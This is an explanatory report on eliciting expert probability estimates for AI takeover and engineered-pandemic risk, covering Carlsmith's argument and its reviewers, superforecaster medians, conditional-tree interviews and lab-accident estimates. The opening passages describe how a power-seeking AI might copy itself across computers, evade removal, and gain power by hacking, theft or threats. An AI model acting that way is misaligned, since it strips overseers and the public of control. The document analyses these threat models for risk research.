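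Computer security specialists can judge how an AI system might gain access to other machines, how long it could stay hidden and how hard it would be to remove. Carlsmith contrasts a system that its laboratory shuts down after noticing it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems made security specialists' evidence more relevant to these questions. But their experience is still mostly with human attackers, and defenders will have better AI tools too, so today's evidence could overstate or understate the risk.

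International relations scholars study whether governments cooperate against a shared danger. Carlsmith is encouraged that nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. He finds climate change discouraging because emissions remain a problem, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. A specialist could judge which comparison is closer, but none of these cases involves a technology that works against the people trying to control it.

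No established discipline covers the step from serious damage to disempowerment. Carlsmith lists many ways a system might gain power, such as hacking, earning or stealing money, controlling automated factories, hiring or threatening people, and developing new weapons. Security specialists, financial regulators, engineers and military analysts each know about some of these methods. Nobody has studied a case in which such methods combined to remove nearly everyone from power for good, and success would depend on how they combined and how people fought back. Alignment researchers have discussed the scenario more than anyone else, so they know the arguments, but they have no cases to learn from either.

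Even the meaning of the outcome is unclear. Garfinkel says he finds it hard to give disempowerment a probability because he doesn't know how to picture it. Killing or imprisoning everyone would obviously count, but he is unsure about a world in which computer emulations of human minds come to dominate the economy, as in a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson. Carlsmith replies that he would also count worlds in which AI systems leave people unharmed but take away their resources and opportunities. A planner would need to say which of these worlds count before asking any discipline for a probability.

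The last premise mostly concerns values. Someone who thinks the AI systems might build a good future will give it a lower probability than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything that will happen. A planner who wants to prevent disempowerment for its own sake can leave this premise out and use Carlsmith's 5.4% for the earlier premises combined.

### What the reviewers estimated

Twelve people wrote the published reviews, and eleven of them answered in a form close enough to Carlsmith's to compare with his figures. The backgrounds below roughly describe the reviewers' work around the time of their reviews.

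| Reviewer | Background | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
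| Neel Nanda | Alignment research | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | Software engineering on an AI research team | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | Philosophy | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
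| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous | Academic computer science | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The twelfth reviewer, the alignment researcher Nate Soares, preferred a shorter chain of premises. He gave 85% for feasibility, 95% for a premise similar to alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe if both are true, and put the total above 77%. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public. None of the named reviewers worked mainly on computer security, so the panel was weakest on whether people could stop a takeover.

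A reviewer's discipline is a poor guide to their total estimate. The four philosophers range from 0.00002% to 12%, and the two alignment researchers gave 9% and more than 77%. Most of the gap between Thorstad and the others comes from his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had answered 40% for both, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7%. The two reviewers with the closest ties to AI engineering, both anonymous, gave the highest figures for feasibility, 90% and over 99%, but two people are too few to show that their field agrees.

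Superforecasters estimated the same premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected their reviews and then let them question one another as a team. Their final medians in May 2023 were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for serious damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for existential catastrophe. Their median for all the premises together was 1%. Some of them were also AI experts, so their estimates don't cleanly separate forecasting skill from specialist knowledge.

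The superforecasters rated the first three steps, taken together, as more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for those steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The largest gap is over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs and neither side has cases to cite.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. Few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuaded him, and he questions how much weight their raw numbers deserve on forecasts this far ahead. He had also already taken into account that other thoughtful people think the risk is lower. He is especially reluctant to defer on the existential catastrophe premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. The same superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, but a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence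 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap. A planner who asks machine learning researchers about feasibility may get very different answers depending on which kind of system the question describes.

### An economic decomposition

Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into four factors. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. If it does, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. If that happens, p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Finally, p₄ is the probability that an AI whose goals were good at first fails to correct them when circumstances change, for example when its activities turn out to have harmful side effects. The probability of extinction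 or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every factor is 50%, the first term is 12.5%, the second is 6.25%, and the total is about 19%.

This takeover can be voluntary, because it includes people handing over decisions for efficiency. In Carlsmith's chain, misaligned systems take power from people, whereas in the economists' version people may give up power first and discover afterwards whether the AI's goals were good. Economists can therefore say more about p₂ than about Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. The formula has no factor for recovery, since Growiec and Prettner expect AI to improve so much faster than human abilities that people could not reverse a takeover. Evidence from security specialists could affect the result only through p₂, before the takeover is complete. p₃ and p₄ are questions for alignment researchers, whose literature the two economists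 rely on heavily when discussing them.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no one who had elicited expert estimates of the four factors. Their values are illustrations chosen to match totals that well-known people have given. For Elon Musk's estimate of 10% to 20%, they use p₁ = 100%, p₂ = 80%, p₃ = 10% and p₄ = 10%, which gives 15%. For the estimate of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they use 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which gives 20%. The totals are close, but AI probably takes control in the first case and people probably keep it in the second. Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute the values to the people named. Carlsmith's reviewers come closest to providing expert estimates of the factors, but their answers don't fit the formula because they estimated different events under different assumptions.

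### Letting experts choose the steps

Carlsmith, Growiec and Prettner chose the steps before anyone else estimated them. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts to propose the steps. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would substantially change their estimate, usually at three dates before 2100, and said what their estimate would be if each one happened.

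Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 3% and the chance that an AI system will seize control of a power grid by 2040 at 20%. If the event would raise their estimate to 11%, its absence must lower the estimate to 1%, because 20% of 11% plus 80% of 1% is 3%. A question is informative if the answer is likely to move the estimate a long way. A forecaster should expect to learn very little from asking about an event that would raise the risk to 50% but has almost no chance of happening.

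The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their minds. Among questions to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The highest score went to a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffective response. The second-highest went to a question about whether AI systems would take away people's rights on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Judging how likely these events are requires knowledge of governments and institutions as well as of AI.

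The sample can't show what AI experts in general believe, because the researchers found participants through their funders and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts had experience directly relevant to AI risk, such as technical safety or governance. Of the 21, thirteen put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the institute's earlier tournament had answered 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the experts were mostly very concerned and the superforecasters mostly skeptical, so they couldn't tell whether differences came from professional knowledge or initial views.

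Those differences still matter for choosing a panel. Experts found questions about both alignment and concrete harm informative, while superforecasters cared mainly about concrete harm. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split, in which skeptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. A planner who lets only alignment researchers choose the steps may end up with many questions whose answers wouldn't persuade a skeptic, and one who lets only skeptics choose may just as easily leave out questions that experts find informative.

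### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

Critics of chains like Carlsmith's call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to make the total too low. If the right probability for each of six premises were 90%, the total would be 53%, but someone who cautiously gave 80% each time would get 26%.

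Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one, which can make the total too low. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is difficult, and serious damage has a 65% chance if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance of both difficult alignment and serious damage is 26%. The overall chance of serious damage is 29%, and someone who multiplied 40% by that figure instead of by 65% would get less than 12%. The total can also be too low because a catastrophe might happen without every premise being true. Carlsmith accepts this last point and treats his total as a lower bound.

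His main reply is that shortening the chain can also mislead, because one broad question can hide how many conditions an event really needs. He also restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, since he had already thought in terms of six premises and, as he admits, chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones.

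Soares and Lifland object to framing the risk as a chain that begins with safety and lists the steps to disaster. They think this could make survival look like the default, when a good outcome may also need several things to go right. Carlsmith tried rewording his premises as statements about avoiding disaster, but the steps stayed the same. Testing the objection properly would require working out which conditions a safe future needs and how likely each one is.

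The estimates give the critics some support. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. Neither gap proves that multiplying caused an error. Kokotajlo's total may include routes that the premises don't cover, and multiplying a group's medians can give a different result from taking the median of its members' own products. For instance, if three people assigned two premises 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the medians would multiply to 4%, but the median of their individual products (18%, 18% and 4%) would be 18%.

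When each discipline is asked about a different step, its experts can more easily ignore the earlier steps. A security specialist asked only "could people stop an AI system from taking control?" will probably picture the systems they deal with now. The question has to describe a world in which APS systems exist, companies depend on them, and some have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The specialist has to answer as if that world were real, even if they find it implausible.

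## Which disciplines can judge each step towards an engineered pandemic?

An engineered pandemic could start with an attack or a laboratory accident. An attacker has to want to cause a pandemic, get hold of a suitable pathogen and release it. An accident only requires an altered pathogen to escape from a laboratory studying it, most likely by infecting a worker. In either case, the pathogen then has to spread from person to person despite the efforts of doctors and governments and kill a large number of people, and extinction is a further step beyond that.

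The table gives a rough match between the steps and the disciplines that know most about them.

| Step | Discipline with the best claim | Main gap in its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: somebody tries to cause a pandemic | Terrorism and intelligence studies | Few cases, and some of the evidence is secret |
| Accident: a pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Biosafety | Laboratories don't notice or report every infection |
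| Capability: the attacker can make a dangerous pathogen | Virology and synthetic biology | Little evidence about people without training |
| Release: the attacker sets up, avoids the police and infects the first people | Terrorism and intelligence studies | Hardly any attempts with contagious pathogens |
| Spread: the outbreak becomes a pandemic | Epidemiology, with virology | Nobody knows how an altered virus behaves in people until it infects them |
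| Response: people contain the outbreak or fail to | Public health | Success depends on politics and public trust |
| Death toll | Epidemiology and medicine | No modern pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity |
| Extinction: nobody survives, or too few to recover | None | No case |

Terrorism researchers can count past attempts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed anyone. They also count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons, mostly before an international treaty banned them. These records help in estimating how often small attacks will occur, but are little help in understanding the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible. A few such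 people have existed, including in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

Practical experience matters most at the capability step. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this in the near term as much as people expect. Others are more worried, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement partly to the lack of any real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

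Public health specialists can estimate from evidence what better preparation would achieve against ordinary outbreaks. The World Bank thinks that bringing all countries' human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use this figure, but assume the same spending would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker aiming for extinction would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical treatment. Public health specialists have no evidence about the 1% figure.

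### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on part of the chain. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, and wanted to know how much more dangerous the world would become if AI systems gave untrained people laboratory skills. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. He counts an attack as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His formula is

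expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

Righetti rates the evidence for each factor himself. The last column below is a judgment about whom a planner should ask.

| Factor | Righetti's estimate for today | Evidence | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the relevant education and enough money | 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates, 20 million science graduates, 200 million others | High | Statisticians and economists |
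| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% of the biologists, 1% of the science graduates | Low | Virologists |
| O: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as the police | Between a third and two-thirds, depending on the group | Medium | Terrorism researchers |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million biologists, 0.03 per million science graduates | Low | Terrorism researchers and intelligence agencies |
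| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Low | Virologists and epidemiologists |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | High | Epidemiologists |

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could now engineer a virus and get past the practical obstacles. Very few of them would want to, so he puts the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year. These results are medians from simulations in which he varied the factors together, so multiplying the central estimates in the table gives somewhat different answers.

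Righetti rates the evidence for three of the six factors as low, and no single discipline covers all three. Experts disagreed strongly about L. Some told him that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. He estimated L by combining a published estimate by 12 experts, a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters, and error rates from other technical work, including surgery. The survey answers spanned several orders of magnitude. Asking virologists therefore doesn't produce a narrow range, even for the step they know best.

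R matters as much as L because the result is proportional to both. If the rates in the table also apply to people who would fail, they imply that two or three people in the world start such an attempt every year, almost none of them with a doctorate. A virologist has no way of knowing whether that is plausible, but a terrorism researcher could compare the estimate with known plots. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data.

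Judging some factors takes expertise from two disciplines. The chance that a science graduate could make a virus depends on how long they keep trying. In the survey Righetti used, the median estimate of the chance of success rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. He estimates from studies of bomb plots, lone-actor terrorism and past biological crimes that about half of would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required. At that rate, only 8% of those who put in a month would still be trying after a year. Virologists can judge the chance of success after a year's practice, but terrorism researchers know more about how many people would keep trying that long.

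The factors also depend on one another. Several reviewers pointed out that someone able to succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than average at avoiding the police. A terrorism researcher who estimated O from the record of ordinary lone attackers, many of whom are careless, would therefore get too low a figure. Righetti raised his estimates for this reason.

He then asks what would happen if AI systems crossed two thresholds and no new safeguards were added. The first is met if a randomized trial finds that AI help enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and the second if a panel of security experts judges attack plans made with AI help to be satisfactory. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths to 14,000. If AI could also help people identify more dangerous viruses, expected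 deaths would rise to 50,000. The first threshold is still hypothetical. In a 2026 trial of 153 novices, help from mid-2025 AI models produced no significant improvement overall.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year today and 0.6% if AI crossed both thresholds, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read his work first, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had made their estimates independently.

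A planner can't combine Righetti's 0.15% with a survey's estimate of catastrophe in one set of priors. His threshold of 10,000 deaths is about 80,000 times lower than a tenth of humanity, and the top of his range for D, 10 million deaths, is still about 80 times too low. His figure is also annual. If the risk stayed the same for 75 years, the chance of at least one lone-wolf epidemic would be about 11%. But he leaves out accidents, states and larger terrorist groups, and states have had far more money and expertise than any lone attacker.

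### How likely is a laboratory accident?

The best-documented quarrel between disciplines over pandemic risk concerns experiments on bird flu. The H5N1 strain has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it does not pass easily between people. Two teams altered it to see whether it could, one led by the virologist Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the result that caused the most alarm, which was that Fouchier's altered virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful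 in mammals.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and roughly estimated the risk of a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby then worked at a center for health security. They used US records for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which showed 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of influenza suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

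To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The low figure looks like a mistake, since 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million. That number also fits their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

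Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that the earlier estimate left out the precautions in his laboratory. He calculated that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, which is the product of the reductions he applied.

| Fouchier's reason for lowering the estimate | Reduction | The objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
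|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people work in the facility | about 14 times | The records are too small to rule out a much higher rate |
| Staff handle the virus in sealed cabinets and receive extra training | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | about 3 times | It may not work against a new strain, and the original accident rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
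| Prompt antiviral treatment prevents 80% of infections | 5 times | Somebody has to notice the exposure first |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 times | Clinical evidence suggests 5 to 8 times |
| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 times | It fails if nobody notices the infection or if it happens elsewhere |
| The altered virus spreads less well in people than pandemic influenza does | 2 times | Fouchier and others had earlier stressed how dangerous it was |

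Lipsitch and Inglesby set out these objections in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). The first is statistical. When no events have been observed, a standard rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the number of observations. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could still be almost 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% they began with. They add that workers in several other countries have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories.

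Their most damaging criticism is that Fouchier multiplied the factors for the precautions as if each would fail independently. Treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so both fail if nobody does. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, either thinking it was harmless or not knowing that it contained a dangerous strain. Sealed cabinets and a trained, vaccinated team would not protect the people who received the material.

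There is also a limit to how confident anyone can be in a number as small as Fouchier's. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 99% chance that his reasoning is right and a 1% chance that the correct number is instead the lower figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, 0.01% a year. The reader's overall estimate should then be about one in a million a year, which is at least 30,000 times higher than Fouchier's and comes almost entirely from the 1% chance that he is wrong.

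His criticism still has some merit. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that an assessment should give credit to laboratories that take extra precautions. Their upper estimate of deaths also assumes that the altered virus would spread like ordinary influenza while remaining as deadly as H5N1 appears to be in people. Fouchier argued that the true death rate from H5N1 could be much lower than 60%, since mild cases go unrecorded. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missed cases, but agreed that the question was unsettled.

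Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, later assessed the risks in detail for the US government. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report its estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. Because this estimate covers the whole country rather than one laboratory, it implies a lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's.

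The sides roughly followed disciplines. An epidemiologist and a health security specialist thought the experiments too risky, while a virologist who conducted them thought the risk negligible. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) note in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* that 22 virologists had announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they wanted to extend the research to H7N9, another deadly strain. But virologists were divided over an experiment that made a third strain, H7N1, able to spread through the air between ferrets. Three prominent virologists wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks, but Wain-Hobson (2014), also a virologist, disagreed in *An Avian H7N1 Gain-of-Function Experiment of Great Concern*.

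Fouchier also had a stake in the outcome, and declared his research funding and a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to run the official assessment. A planner could instead ask each discipline only about its own step. The reductions for accident records, equipment and quarantine mainly concern biosafety, and together account for a factor of about 14,000. The rest, a factor of nearly 3,000, concern how vaccines, drugs and the virus work in the body, which virologists and doctors can judge better. Both sides' fields were therefore relevant, but the largest part of the gap lay in biosafety, which neither side represented.

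One virological question was whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) reports that transmission rates in ferrets explain 66% of the variation in human rates between influenza subtypes, although small samples rule out firm conclusions about any one virus. If the link were weak, the altered viruses would be less dangerous, but the experiments would also be less useful for predicting pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of such strains are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which they would still consider very high, and health officials who relied on the experiments would be responding to harmless strains three times out of four.

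### From a pandemic to extinction

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability that biological weapons would cause human extinction. They used three methods because they had little confidence in any of the methods, and they described the results as rough guesses.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Step with the least support |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks | 0.05% to 2% | The participants' own judgment |
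| Estimates for pandemics that start in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1 in 10,000 such pandemics leads to extinction |
| Pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | 1 in 10 events that kill 5 billion people leads to extinction |

The survey participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the two figures as a range. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried than most.

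For the second method, they began with Gryphon Scientific's range for accidents in American research. They doubled it because the firm judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

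The third method relies on a regularity in records of violence. The deadlier an attack, the rarer it is, and the frequency falls at a steady rate. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If the pattern continued far beyond any attack on record, the share that killed more than 5 billion people would be

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

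If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is 0.00014% a year. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.00005%. It assumes a new war every two years and a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause deaths on that scale.

The conference's 2% is about 140 times the highest result from the third method and 12,500 times the lowest from the second. Part of the gap comes from scope, because the research method omits attackers with no connection to such research and the historical method assumes that the future will resemble the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that neither method accounts for what they see as the main danger, that technology will make advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Conference participants could take this into account, but nobody can tell how well they did so. Each method also relies on a guessed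 probability that mass death would lead to extinction.

Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a pathogen would infect and kill, but extinction also depends on whether the survivors could find food, have children and avoid other dangers as services collapsed. Survivors might include people on remote islands or with rare genetic resistance. Conservation biologists have seen disease wipe out species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. Historians can describe peoples whom disease almost destroyed, such as the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost an estimated 98% of their population to European diseases. Demographers, anthropologists and agricultural scientists would know something about how survivors might recover. None of these fields studies the extinction of a species with a global population and modern technology.

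The guesses about this step assume different starting points, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 once 5 billion people have died, and at 1 in 10,000 for any pandemic that comes out of research. Both could be right if one research pandemic in a thousand killed 5 billion people. A planner who asks experts about extinction should state how many people have already died in the scenario, so that they all judge the same one.

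### Are high estimates of extinction exaggerated?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total among Carlsmith's named reviewers, thinks that prominent estimates of biological risk are too high. Many leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a post on his blog, Thorstad gives a dozen preliminary reasons for doubt, drawn from the views of biosecurity experts, public health experts and policymakers who are skeptical of a high near-term risk. He argues that the case made so far does not overcome these reasons, and complains that effective altruists have been reluctant to tell him exactly what the threat is.

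Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures give him some support. Of their three methods, only the conference survey produces a figure above 1%, and the other two produce figures at least 70 times lower. The generalist forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament thought engineered pathogens were 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. At that ratio, a 1% chance of extinction would require an 80% chance of the smaller catastrophe.

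People who give high estimates can reply that the ratio doesn't apply to the danger they have in mind. They may be counting a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves many survivors, or thinking of a future attacker who designs several pathogens to kill everyone, which would make extinction much more likely once the attack began. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that no known disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, deadliness and resistance to treatment, but that each exists separately and biotechnology might combine them.

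Righetti leaves out part of his discussion of how attackers might release a virus because it is sensitive, and others who work on these risks have the same reason to hold back. Withholding such details protects the public, but it also prevents outsiders such as Thorstad from checking the argument. A planner could ask virologists with security clearance to read the withheld details and report whether they support a high estimate.

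Thorstad's appeal to expert opinion is weaker than his point about the missing arguments. A few skeptical papers can't establish what most specialists believe, and specialists who doubt that terrorists could cause a pandemic soon are not addressing the broader question of whether anyone, including a state, could do so by 2100. Public health experts have no special knowledge of whether a pandemic could lead to human extinction, so their confidence that it won't needs as much scrutiny as an effective altruist's fear that it will.

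## How far apart are the groups' estimates of AI risk?

Carlsmith's reviewers were too few to represent their disciplines, but four projects have collected estimates of AI risk from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute held its tournament in 2022, and since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same panel repeatedly over three years. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, surveys machine learning researchers. The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting for leaders of work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and its organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026.

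The groups' medians range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of about 66. The gap is partly because the groups did not all estimate the same event.

| Group | When they answered | Sample | Outcome | Median | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | June to October 2022 | 89 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Tournament AI experts |
| AI experts, tournament | June to October 2022 | 32 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Tournament superforecasters |
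| Superforecasters, tournament | June to October 2022 | 89 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | Tournament AI experts, and roughly LEAP |
| AI experts, tournament | June to October 2022 | 32 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | Tournament superforecasters, and roughly LEAP |
| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | Four professional groups; 277 people answered an earlier wave | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 if progress is slow | 2% | Roughly the tournament's catastrophe figures |
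| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | The same panel | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 if progress is rapid | 10% | Roughly the tournament's catastrophe figures |
| Machine learning researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | The December 2024 survey |
| Machine learning researchers | December 2024 | 1,489 answers to three versions of the question | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10%, on the general version | The October 2023 survey |
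| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | Nothing exactly |

The tournament allows the most direct comparison, because its AI experts and superforecasters answered identical questions in the same months. The experts' median was about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times as high for catastrophe. LEAP uses the same threshold for catastrophe, but its experts answered almost four years later and had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, whereas each tournament participant gave one overall estimate.

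The machine learning researchers' figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's extinction figures, because AI Impacts included disempowerment in the outcome and set no deadline. A researcher who expected an AI takeover in 2150 should have counted it. The safety leaders' question had a deadline but didn't mention AI, so respondents should also have counted human extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

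### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts by contacting organizations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified them by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. The analysts chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Some accounts of the tournament swap the two totals, but the expert groups add up to 80.

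The experts were therefore selected on their credentials, and they included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think tank staff. The analysts put all the AI experts in one category, so the 3% figure can't be attributed specifically to machine learning researchers or to alignment researchers. At least one participant later wrote that the institute had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, but this doesn't show how common such errors were.

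In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute warns that the experts who signed up are not representative of their fields. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

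Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages between June and October 2022. They first made individual forecasts, then refined them in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged views only after months of work. The institute required participants to write down their reasons and awarded prizes for good ones. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

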